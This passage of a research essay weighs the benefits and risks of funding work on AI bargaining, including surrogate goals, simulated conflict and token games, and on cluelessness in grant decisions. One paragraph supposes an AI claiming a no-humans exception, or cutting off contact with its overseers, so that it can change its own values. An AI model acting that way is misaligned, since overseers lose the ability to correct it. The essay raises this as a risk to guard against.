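Supporters of the research usually reply that they aim for differential progress, which means advancing protective abilities faster than dangerous ones. DiGiovanni wants this for cooperative commitments in particular. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that tools such as trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed may favour cooperation over coercion. They also ask whether joint commitments, such as contracts, might be safer than unilateral ones.

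The last suggestion is a useful test for projects on threats. A threatener wants to bind itself without the target's consent, so a tool that works only when both parties agree is much less useful to it. But such a tool is ideal for the two shops, because both want the deal and only their customers would object. A funder therefore needs to consider who an agreement would harm as well as who has to consent to it.

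Dafoe and colleagues also argue more broadly that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make the world better off. One of their reasons is that gains in cooperative skill add up, while gains in coercive skill largely cancel out when everyone makes them, much as two chess players who take the same lessons remain evenly matched. They also point to history, in which larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to modern states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

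Their argument about cancelling out is weakest for the threats that matter most here. They acknowledge that it works best when coercion only transfers wealth between parties. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, and argue that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive because leaders who have them became more cautious. But this is a single historical case, and it could have ended very differently if an automated system such as Perimeter had acted on a false alarm.

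Coercive skills also cancel out only if both sides have them. In the early years of AI bargaining, a few developers may be far ahead of everyone they deal with. Publishing the methods widely would help the others catch up, but it would also help those who make threats. Differential progress is therefore a good reason to prefer some projects to others, but it doesn't justify assuming that work on cooperation is safe because of its purpose.

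### Could preventing small failures lead to larger ones?

Even research that works as intended might do harm by delaying a failure until AI systems are more powerful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make this argument in the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, using the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

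Their argument about AI has the same structure. They assume that AI will eventually suffer a serious safety failure, which they define as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people. They also assume that a failure will probably be worse the more powerful AI is when it happens, and that safety measures will tend to delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. If all of this is true, and people should not do what they expect to make things worse, then people should not take such measures. Applied to bargaining, this argument would mean letting AI agents have damaging conflicts now, before anyone trusts them with weapons or power grids.

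The argument depends heavily on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early conflict would do 10 units of harm and a later one 100. If bargaining research prevents the early conflict but the later one is certain to happen, the first failure becomes ten times worse. But if the research leaves only a 5 per cent chance of the later conflict, the expected harm from that conflict is 5 units, less than the 10 from the early one.

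Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to fall short because it depends on fallible people and has to be nearly perfect, while destruction does not require precision. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can make AI perfectly safe, but it does not show that every safety measure leaves an unacceptably high chance of failure.

The argument also compares only first failures. A fall ends the climber's climb, but a small AI disaster could be followed by a large one. Suppose the early conflict would do 10 units of harm and the later one 100, and that without the early conflict the later one has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Preventing the early conflict then leaves an expected harm of 50, so letting it happen is worthwhile only if people learn enough from it to bring the chance of the later one below 40 per cent.

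Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar problem, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. They answer that AI is different because later disasters are less certain and an early one might lead to better precautions. The case against preventing small failures therefore depends on how much people would learn from them, which nobody knows.

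Some research on threats would supply those lessons without a real disaster. DiGiovanni, for example, tests whether a model makes rash commitments in order to find failures while they are still harmless. The argument is a stronger objection to work that removes the visible symptoms of a problem than to work that exposes the problem. It is also weaker against methods that make conflict less destructive whenever it occurs, since these could reduce the harm of a later failure too. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind unless the measures encourage faster development.

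Guest and colleagues warn that an improvement may make a system safe enough for a company to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for everyone else. As an invented example, suppose a company would gain 5 by deploying a negotiating agent, and a serious conflict would cost the company 100 and outsiders 900. At a 10 per cent chance of conflict, the company expects to lose 5 and keeps the agent off the market. Research then cuts the chance to 4 per cent, so the company expects to gain 1 and deploys the agent. Outsiders now expect to lose 36, even though the agent is much safer than before. Deployment would benefit society as a whole only if the chance of conflict fell below 0.5 per cent.

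This worry seems more realistic than the doomed climber, because companies often don't bear all the harm from accidents they cause. It applies most clearly to research that solves a problem holding back deployment, such as agents that frequently reach deadlock. Guest and colleagues think rules that let regulators block dangerous deployments could prevent much of the harm, and they are still confident that alignment work can be very beneficial overall.

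## Could a method for avoiding conflict make bargaining worse?

Attempts to reduce conflict can backfire by leading the parties to make higher demands, which then clash, or lower demands, which invite exploitation. Supporters of safe Pareto improvements hope to avoid both dangers by leaving demands unchanged and reducing the damage when bargaining fails.

DiGiovanni defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the agents' strategies. He treats each strategy as a program that determines what an agent does given what the others have committed to. Let *p* be the list of programs the agents would have used, and *f*(*p*) the list after the change. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every *p* in some specified set, each agent does at least as well under *f*(*p*) as under *p*.

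"Safe" refers to the phrase "for every *p*". An agreement to split a resource equally is not safe in this sense, because an AI that would otherwise have won 60 per cent ends up with less. A safe Pareto improvement must leave even that AI no worse off, so the parties can accept one without agreeing on what is fair or on who would have won.

This definition does not require demands to stay the same. DiGiovanni treats that as a separate property, demand preservation, which holds when each agent demands exactly what its original strategy demanded. His two main examples, surrogate goals and simulated conflict, are designed to have this property.

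### Surrogate goals

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published the first formal model of the broader idea in 2022.

Suppose an AI looks after a company's servers. The company has it build a successor that also looks after the servers but dislikes anyone running a certain pointless calculation. A rival can now threaten either to wreck the servers or to run the calculation, and the successor is equally likely to concede to either threat. The rival threatens to run the calculation because that takes slightly fewer resources than an attack.

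Suppose the rival, like the threatener in the earlier model, gains 10 from a concession and loses 5 by attacking, but loses 4 by running the calculation. If the successor concedes 40 per cent of the time, the rival expects to gain 1 by threatening an attack and 1.6 by threatening the calculation. If the company loses 10 from a concession and 50 from an attack, its expected loss falls from 34 to 4 when the rival threatens the calculation instead. The successor still concedes just as often, but when it refuses, the rival only wastes computing time.

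An AI doesn't have to acquire a new goal for this to work. DiGiovanni points out that it only needs to concede to harmless threats as readily as it would to equally credible real threats that are slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. That difference gives threateners a reason to switch to harmless threats. It can be larger if they doubt that the target will respond to a harmless threat.

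However, reducing what a rival loses by carrying out a threat can also encourage more threats. If the successor conceded only 30 per cent of the time, the rival would lose 0.5 on average by threatening an attack, so it would leave the company alone. But it would gain 0.2 on average by threatening the calculation, and the company would lose 3 on average through concessions it would never otherwise have made. If carrying out the calculation instead of the attack saved the rival only 0.1 rather than 1, this problem would arise only when the chance of concession was between about 32.9 and 33.3 per cent. DiGiovanni allows for a very small increase in demands of this kind, and calls surrogate goals an approximate safe Pareto improvement.

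### Simulated conflict

In simulated conflict, agents bargain as they otherwise would, but agree to simulate a war and honour the result if they fail to reach a deal. In the earlier example of a pot worth 100, a real war between evenly matched sides was worth 40 to each, because each lost 10 by fighting. A simulated war is worth 50 to each. If one side had an 80 per cent chance of winning, a real war would be worth 70 to it and 10 to its opponent, while a simulated war would be worth 80 and 20. Each side again gains 10, and the stronger side keeps its advantage.

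A lottery can also replace conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two parties that would go to war over territory. They tell their delegates to accept a lottery instead, in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, though he warns of important differences.

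The improvement can be much smaller than this. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a powerful AI that will succeed them. One demands a 50 per cent share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each could keep its demand but add a rule that if talks fail and the other has a similar rule, both will try to seize control without using doomsday devices. They would still fight, but neither would set off the device.

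A simulated war can replace a real one only if the parties keep their word. The loser still has its weapons and may have a strong reason to use them, so the parties need the same ability to commit that makes threats credible.

### If conflict is cheap, why not demand more?

Even if a safe Pareto improvement leaves the original demands unchanged, agents who expect to use it may demand more from the start. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

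The earlier contest over 60 per cent of a resource shows how a method for avoiding conflict could make bargaining worse. A real fight left each AI with 20, so locking in a demand for 60 was better than staying flexible only if the chance that the rival had also locked was below one third. If an evenly matched simulated war replaces the fight, each AI gets 50 on average when both have locked. Locking is then better whatever the rival does, because it yields 60 instead of 50 against a flexible rival and 50 instead of 40 against a locked one.

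This does no harm if both AIs use simulated conflict. But suppose half of an AI's rivals use the method, and the AI has to lock in its demand before it learns whether the rival it faces is one of them. If users and non-users are equally likely to have locked in a demand, a clash leaves the AI with 35 on average, and locking in is the better choice as long as the chance of meeting a locked-in rival is below two thirds. The AI will therefore make high demands where it would previously have been flexible, and its clashes with non-users will be real fights.

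Whether the method reduces harm overall then depends on how often its users meet each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that without the method 10 per cent of encounters end in conflict and each conflict does 100 units of harm, so the average harm is 10 units per encounter. The method makes conflict between users harmless, but the rate of conflict in all other encounters rises to 15 per cent. If *s* is the share of encounters that are between users, the average harm is 15(1 − *s*), which is below 10 only when *s* is more than one third.

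If agents meet at random, about 58 per cent of them have to be users before a third of encounters are between users. That may be too pessimistic, since it assumes that non-users also fight each other more often. If the rate of conflict rises to 15 per cent only when a user meets a non-user, the average loss changes as follows:

| Share of agents using the method | Average loss per encounter |
|---|---|
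| None | 10 |
| 25% | 11.25 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 75% | 6.25 |
| All | 0 |

In this example, the method makes things worse until half of all agents use it, so it could do harm while it spreads even if it would be very beneficial once everyone used it. These figures leave out what non-users lose by giving in to higher demands.

Nobody seems to have measured how much bargainers would raise their demands if they expected conflict to be less damaging. If the rate of conflict rose only to 12 per cent in encounters where at least one side doesn't use the method, the method would help once both sides used it in a sixth of all encounters. If the rate rose to 20 per cent, both sides would have to use it in half of them.

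### Two ways to keep demands fixed

Agents may refuse to take part in a safe Pareto improvement if they think it will expose them to higher demands. DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that could reassure them, though he says his definitions may change.

Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had refused to take part. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would refuse.

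An AI can meet one condition without the other. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part, so it satisfies participation independence. But it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that this counterpart would refuse, so it violates foreknowledge independence. An AI might do this if it expected most of its counterparts to take part and chose a single demand for all of them.

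Participation independence protects agents that join, because joining doesn't weaken their bargaining position. Foreknowledge independence also protects agents that stay out, because they face the same demands as they would if the method were unavailable. DiGiovanni is unsure exactly why agents should insist on foreknowledge independence, although some researchers consider it important. Funders may have one reason to care about it. In the invented example, if foreknowledge independence holds, the rate of conflict with non-users stays at 10 per cent, so the method helps however few agents use it. With participation independence alone, that rate could still rise to 15 per cent.

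Having an AI adopt a surrogate goal before it commits to any demands could help. The AI would then have something to lose when others threaten that goal, which gives it a reason not to make reckless demands. Its predecessor has less reason to hold back if it sets the demands first, because it knows that later threats will target something it doesn't care about.

But people make many of the relevant decisions long before this. Oesterheld, whom DiGiovanni quotes, imagines having an AI manage his resources in 20 years. He says it would be a problem if knowing he would use surrogate goals changed many of his decisions in the meantime, such as how to train his AI systems. DiGiovanni also connects foreknowledge independence with a critique by Kovarik, whose main objection is that the framing of the idea is unrealistic. That objection seems strong here because a mathematical model can begin with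 a fixed original strategy, while a company chooses how to train its AI knowing which bargaining methods will be available. Outsiders would find it very hard to check what the company would have done without that knowledge.

But withholding the research might not prevent the problem. DiGiovanni thinks sufficiently advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any help, and if they do, the temptation to demand more will arise anyway. Work on how to resist that temptation could then be more valuable than further work on making conflict less destructive.

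### Better than which alternative?

Oesterheld sees another problem, a gap in the theoretical justification for these methods. In the model he published with Conitzer, representatives play a game on people's behalf and by default pursue those people's real goals. A safe Pareto improvement gives the representatives a different game to play, and everyone does at least as well as they would have by default. But this doesn't show that people should choose the new game over every other instruction they could give.

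Suppose an owner expects a payoff of 40 by default and 50 from a safe Pareto improvement. If it thinks its rival will back down, it may expect 55 from telling its representative to be much tougher instead. The improvement is still better than the default, but the owner has no reason to choose it. If both owners think this way, they may end up in a worse conflict than the one the method was meant to prevent.

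One response, taken by DiGiovanni and colleagues, is to look for changes that improve on any strategy the agents might have chosen, so the improvement doesn't depend on a particular default. They also ask whether agents that care only about their own expected payoffs would adopt such a change.

In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting. The players may be wrong about each other. For example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time, and their principals get these payoffs:

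| Time slot both choose | First principal | Second principal |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This may happen because each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, expecting the other to give way. To avoid losing the meeting, both can use renegotiation programs. These make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash, each program switches to slot 3 if the other would do the same.

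DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each player always prefers to be willing to renegotiate. Each can also secure at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the scheduling example this payoff is 1, the same as a principal gets when its assistant gives in completely. Offering this fallback does not reward a stubborn opponent, because the opponent gets no more from it than from a complete concession.

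This guarantee is modest. If two AIs can divide a resource in any proportion, giving everything to one of them is efficient, so an AI may be guaranteed only the payoff it gets from receiving nothing. That would still be valuable if the alternative were a catastrophic war. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players can end up with no more than the guarantee.

The result depends on strong assumptions too. A player has to believe that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, meaning that if the two programs don't end up renegotiating, the other program will treat it as though it had never offered. DiGiovanni notes the objection that agents may rely on crude signals, such as whether counterparts use safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against those that do. They might prefer crude signals because they fear that using more detailed information would let others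 exploit them.

The proof also assumes that players commit independently and can check exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without independent commitments, but he says it needs more checking. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, found that one of the published algorithms offers its fallback unconditionally, which gives others a reason to bargain aggressively, though this seems easy to fix. Checking how a program would have responded looks much harder for AI systems like today's language models, because reading a model's parameters does not reveal how it would bargain.

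### Safer games that people can check

Some commitments are easier to verify. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes a "token game" in which players write down their choices and reveal them together. The players agree beforehand which real actions will follow from each combination of choices, so anyone watching can see whether they keep the agreement without inspecting an AI's goals or reasoning.

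Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede outright, for payoffs of 8 to the first player and 0 to the second. The second player would never do this by choice, because swerving is always better. But the option makes a total of 8 available for the players to share, and they can use it to improve every outcome:

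| Choices | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the token result is that the first player dares and the second swerves, the second actually concedes and the first pays it 3. If both dare, they choose at random, with a 5 in 12 chance of actually colliding and otherwise both swerving.

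Each payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, which halves both the advantage of daring and the cost of a collision. So in both games, a player who wants to maximise its expected payoff should dare only if the chance that the other will dare is below one sixth. This leaves the temptation to dare unchanged, whereas the simulated war described above made locking in a high demand more attractive. But the token game still depends on players treating the two games the same way, and it can't stop them from preparing differently years earlier because they expect to play the safer one.

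Such improvements don't always exist. In an ordinary two-player game of Chicken, the outcomes in which one player dares and the other swerves are already efficient, so a safe Pareto improvement has to leave both unchanged. The token game has to rescale each player's payoffs linearly, and a linear rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine actions per player to see how often safe Pareto improvements exist. Giving representatives different goals, as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's original model, made such an improvement possible in 6.4 per cent of the games. Token games made one possible in 9.0 per cent without payments and 46.3 per cent with payments.

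But when token games with payments could improve a game, about 71 per cent of the time they could make only one player strictly better off. In other games, the players preferred different improvements and would have had to bargain over which to use. In those cases, the improvement a player's opponent liked best gave the player, on average, only about 9 per cent of its largest possible gain, compared with 46 per cent when the improvements came from changing representatives' goals. So payments make improvements much more common, but they also give players more to disagree about. Random payoffs are a poor guide to real disputes, so these percentages are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often AIs could use them.

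Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose a scheme that works in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary. The players sell an outsider a financial contract that pays out when they reach a bad result in the token game, and they share the price. They must not make other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by committing to strategies that make bad results more likely. The outsider must also be unable to influence the game, because it profits from bad results. If these conditions failed in practice, the scheme would reward the behaviour it was meant to make harmless.

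### Side effects on AI models

Researchers have begun to try surrogate goals in language models. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) compares four ways of making a model respond to harmless threats as it would to real ones. The simplest was to give the model instructions in a prompt. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked about as well as a three-step procedure that guided the model's response. The researchers warn that these methods must not harm the model's behaviour when there is no surrogate threat.

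Training models to avoid conflict could be difficult. A model trained to treat a harmless event as a serious loss might spend resources preventing that event, or give in to people who mention it without making a threat. A model trained to keep its bargaining options open might become indecisive. DiGiovanni acknowledges that attempts to stop AIs from ruling out safe Pareto improvements could have large negative effects on other behaviour. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a model that waits too long to make commitments that would have supported a safe Pareto improvement. Partly for this reason, DiGiovanni plans to focus on narrow failures of reasoning instead of trying to change how models bargain in general.

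Even a narrow change to a developer's rules could have side effects. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. But an AI trying to change its values for another reason could claim that the exception applied, or cut off contact with its overseers to make it apply. Before allowing the exception, the company would need a reliable way to recognise a genuine surrogate goal.

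## Can anyone tell whether the balance is good or bad?

Research on threats could help people make threats, speed up AI development or lead bargainers to demand more. It could also prevent conflicts that would do far more damage. Even a funder that knows exactly what it values has to weigh these effects against each other.

The usual method is to calculate expected value. The funder gives each possible effect a value and a probability, multiplies the two and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant is sure to bring a benefit of 4 but has a probability *p* of causing a harm of 10. Its expected value is 4 − 10*p*. If *p* is 0.3, the grant is worth 1, which is better than the 0 from doing nothing. If *p* is 0.39, it is worth only 0.1, but the funder should still make it unless the money could do more good elsewhere. If *p* is above 0.4, the expected value is negative.

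### How confident can a funder be?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, doubts that anyone trying to improve the long-run future can be much more than 50% confident of helping. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked him whether the odds that an AI safety project does good are more like 60 to 40 or 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought even 51 to 49 was too optimistic. He said that as people learn about more considerations, their confidence should get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a very small number.

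One of his reasons is that reducing one danger often makes another worse. Measures that stop AI systems from taking over could make it easier for the wrong people to take over, and alignment research that only partly works could give developers false confidence. He accepted that 60 to 40 was more reasonable for people with narrower aims.

Karnofsky still thinks AI safety is a great cause to work in. This is consistent, because a slight edge is worth a lot when the stakes are high. A project with a 51 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 and a 49 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is worth 20 on average. But when the possible gains and losses differ in size, the odds of doing good aren't enough to show whether a project is worth funding. If *p* is 0.45, the invented grant has a 55 per cent chance of doing good and still loses 0.5 on average.

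He also agreed that doubling all the work on AI safety would have better than 51 to 49 odds of doing good, because the errors of many projects partly offset each other. If each project independently has a 51 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 49 per cent chance of doing 1 unit of harm, 101 projects have about a 58 per cent chance of doing good overall, and 10,001 projects have about a 98 per cent chance. Research on threats gains much less from this effect because the field is small and many of its projects depend on the same unknowns, such as whether threateners or their targets will be quicker to use new ways of proving commitments.

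A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* puts the chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at "maybe 60%", but with very low resilience, meaning that new evidence could easily change the figure. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses would also give about a 60 per cent chance of heads on the next toss, but a few more tosses would hardly change that estimate. The two figures count the same in an expected value calculation.

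### Reasons that don't cancel out

Some philosophers doubt that people in this position should settle on a single probability. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves starts with a case of ignorance she considers harmless. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and so changes which children they conceive. That might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her. Nobody has more reason to expect a dictator from helping than from walking past, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation, although the actual consequences almost certainly won't.

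Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are different kinds of reasons to expect each option to turn out better, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving out malaria nets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and reasonable people disagree about whether that is good or bad. The effects could be larger than the benefit to the children, and the arguments on each side are not symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

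Research on threats fits her description of the complex case. For example, the benefit of a faster way to verify commitments depends on how often slow verification causes deadlocks, while the harm depends on who adopts it, so a funder can learn little about either from evidence about the other.

Greaves allows that the right response may be to pick a probability and act on it. But she also explores imprecise probabilities, an approach that represents a person's beliefs as the set of all probabilities that the evidence leaves equally open. Suppose the evidence about the invented grant supports only the claim that *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The grant's expected value then lies between −1 and +3, and changes sign at *p* = 0.4. The evidence doesn't favour 0.3 over 0.2 or 0.45, so the middle of the range is not a best guess.

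A range this wide is not unusual for AI. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about backfire risks in AI safety, includes Wiblin's observation that similarly informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

### Effects nobody has thought of

The range may need to be even wider. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that people cannot even conceive of many of the futures their actions could affect, which he calls unawareness. The term also covers futures they can describe only vaguely. For example, "misaligned AIs take over" includes outcomes that differ enormously in value, so giving them all a single precise value would be arbitrary. DiGiovanni also wrote the agenda on safe Pareto improvements, so this doubt comes from someone who works in the field.

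Unawareness of some effects can leave it unclear whether a grant does more good than harm, even when the known risks are well understood. Suppose further study shows that *p* is exactly 0.1, which makes the hypothetical grant worth 3. If effects that nobody has thought of could add or subtract as much as 4, the total could still be anywhere from −1 to 7.

DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness*, a forum post that shares its title with Greaves's paper, that not knowing whether unknown effects are good or bad is no reason to assume they cancel out exactly, like those of helping the old lady. Discovering a new effect should change what people expect of those still undiscovered. The effects people think of may also be a biased sample, perhaps because they look into the possibilities they find interesting.

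DiGiovanni also points to past discoveries that reversed people's views about how to do good. Research on bargaining has similar examples, since making softer demands or making conflict less destructive can give rivals a reason to demand more.

He considers the objection that unawareness is just more uncertainty, and that people make trade-offs under uncertainty all the time. He answers that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are trading off. Another objection is that intuitions about what does good need only be slightly better than chance to be worth following. He replies that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences do beat chance. This seems strong, because forecasters have built their track records on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has been able to check a forecast about the far future. But the reply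 doesn't establish how wide the range should be, and someone who rejects a precise probability as arbitrary has to accept that the ends of the range are partly arbitrary too.

### Choosing with a range

A funder still has to choose between doing nothing, which is worth 0, and making a grant worth somewhere between −1 and +3. If it uses the midpoint of the range, it values the grant at 1 and makes it. This method is simple and takes account of both ends of the range, but the ends are the least certain part of the calculation. If the highest plausible value of *p* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the midpoint would fall to −0.5 and the funder would refuse the grant.

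Magnus Vinding has proposed a graded version of this approach. His essay shared second prize in an August 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Vinding's score is the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges, divided by half the combined width of the ranges. The invented grant scores 0.5 against doing nothing, because its midpoint is 1 and half the width of its range is 2. A narrower range around the same midpoint would score higher. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that the ends of people's ranges are so fuzzy that people often couldn't work out even a degree of preference.

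Under a rule called maximality, an option is permissible unless some other option is better at every probability in the range. The grant is better if *p* is 0.1 and doing nothing is better if *p* is 0.5, so the funder may do either. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) finds the rule plausible but in tension with many priorities that effective altruists propose. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their time and money.

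Maximality is very sensitive to the endpoints of the range for *p*. If *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.39, the funder has to make the grant, but if the upper limit is 0.41 instead, refusing is just as acceptable.

It can also lead a funder to lose value unnecessarily. Suppose another donor offers to add something worth 0.5 to the grant, so the package is worth between −0.5 and 3.5. The funder may exchange the package for making no grant, then exchange that for the original grant. Whatever *p* is, it ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had kept the package. DiGiovanni replies that such arguments assume people should judge each choice only by its future consequences, which he finds much less plausible than his own premises. A funder that remembers the package it gave up can refuse the second exchange.

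Greaves objects instead that if both options were simply permissible, the funder could calmly toss a coin, and such decisions don't feel like that. She finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. This may describe the discomfort better, but it doesn't help the funder decide.

Even when the range for *p* is wide, a funder can rule out some options. Elliott Thornley won the competition with an argument for this. Suppose the funder considers a compromise: a grant half the size, with an extra administrative cost of 0.2, which is worth 1.8 − 5*p*. The compromise beats doing nothing when *p* is 0.1 and beats the full grant when *p* is 0.5. But for every value of *p*, either doing nothing or the full grant is better than the compromise. Tossing a coin between those two is worth 2 − 5*p* on average, which is always 0.2 more than the compromise. So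 the funder can reject the compromise without knowing *p*. Clifton admired the argument, as Aldred and Tremlett report, but it did not change his mind, because an option that is best at one point in the range can be terrible at another.

A cautious funder might instead choose the option with the least bad worst case. Here that means refusing, since 0 is better than −1. But a funder that looks only at the worst case would also refuse a grant worth between −0.01 and 1,000.

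The answer can also depend on whether the funder considers the change a grant makes or the total harm that results. Suppose conflict between AIs will do either 20 units of harm or 5, and the grant would reduce the harm by 3 if conflict is severe but increase it by 1 if conflict is mild. The worst change the grant can make is to add 1 unit of harm, which is a reason to refuse it. But the worst possible total is 17 units with the grant and 20 without it, which is a reason to fund it. So a funder that fears the worst can't assume that refusing is the cautious choice.

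### Setting aside the unclear effects

Another approach, called bracketing, is to base a decision only on the effects one isn't clueless about. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) apply it in *Bracketing Cluelessness* to a choice between a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children and one that gives out malaria nets. In their simplified example, the wish is worth 1 to one child and the nets are worth 10 to another. Future generations gain 50, or lose 100 if resources run out. The chance of resources running out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish, but could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8 if the donor pays for nets. This makes the wish worth 6 overall and the nets between −60 and 15, so the totals don't show which is better. If the donor sets aside the effects on future generations, the nets are better because they are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1.

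Donors can choose the worse option if they set people aside one at a time because the effects on each are unclear. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Ben or Cara, depending on a fact nobody knows. The other option gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara would get nothing under the first. The second option does more good in total, 20 against 11, whatever the fact is. But nobody can tell which option is better for Ben or for Cara, so a donor who sets them both aside will choose the first for Ann's sake.

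Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, and the second option is better for them as a whole. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that also won second prize, defends the person-by-person version by arguing that reasons to help come from individuals, not groups.

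Bracketing sets aside most of the reason for doing research on threats, because the research is mainly meant to help those who might suffer in future conflicts between AIs, and its effects on them are unclear. The main consideration left is the money spent, which could have bought malaria nets. Kollin and colleagues accept this sort of conclusion and argue that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits.

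The obvious objection to bracketing is that being unable to tell whether an effect is good doesn't justify ignoring it, especially if it could be larger than everything else. Bracketing also may not give clear advice about nets. DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the paper and helped judge the competition, says nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and he doubts that the best-justified versions of bracketing will be much use in practice.

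None of these rules is convincing enough to settle a grant by itself. Using the midpoint is probably the most practical when there is good evidence for both ends of the range. For research on threats, the ends are mostly guesses, so a funder that uses the midpoint should check whether modest changes to those guesses would reverse the result.

### Is refusing to fund any safer?

Cluelessness also affects many decisions unrelated to AI conflict. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that even giving out malaria nets is very close to 50–50 between good and harm when judged by its effects on all future generations. Greaves notes that decisions about going to war, choosing a job or having children have the same structure, and that most people make them without being paralysed. She suggests that either the unease about charity is excessive or she has not identified its real source.

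DiGiovanni answers a similar objection by arguing that everyday decisions differ in degree from attempts to improve the future as a whole. People understand fairly well how everyday decisions work out and have often succeeded with similar ones, but he thinks neither is true of those attempts.

The doubt applies equally to refusing a grant. Refusing has a value of 0 only because the funder uses it as the baseline, and the money saved will go to something else with unknown long-run effects. Without the research, threateners might discover the same methods before anyone has prepared a defence. DiGiovanni concludes that an impartial concern for total consequences doesn't justify preferring any action to any other. If he is right, it can't justify blocking this research any more than funding it. People would have to decide on other grounds, and he mentions honesty and compassion as values that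 could still guide them.

Research on threats is harder to judge than malaria nets. A net's direct effect is clearly good, and the doubts are about its later consequences, so a donor can avoid most of the problem by considering only the next 20 years. A funder of research on threats cannot do this, because even the direct effect of a new way to prove commitments may be bad.

Wiblin thought 60 to 40 was about right for work on alignment and security, judged over the next few decades. A tool for proving commitments may have worse odds, and a test that shows whether a model makes rash commitments may have better odds.

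### What could researchers measure?

Narrowing the range for *p* shows whether the grant's value is positive or negative only if the whole range is on one side of the break-even point. Suppose a study shows that *p* is between 0.35 and 0.45. The range is a quarter as wide as before, but the grant could still be worth anything from −0.5 to 0.5. A less precise study that put *p* between 0.1 and 0.35 would be more useful, because the grant would then be worth at least 0.5. Better evidence about the benefit could help just as much. If the benefit were 6 instead of 4, the grant would be worth at least 1 even if *p* were 0.5.

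Several experiments could provide evidence of this kind:

- Researchers could run the same negotiations between AI agents with and without a method that makes conflict less destructive, and measure how much the agents raise their demands. The test should include opponents that don't use the method.
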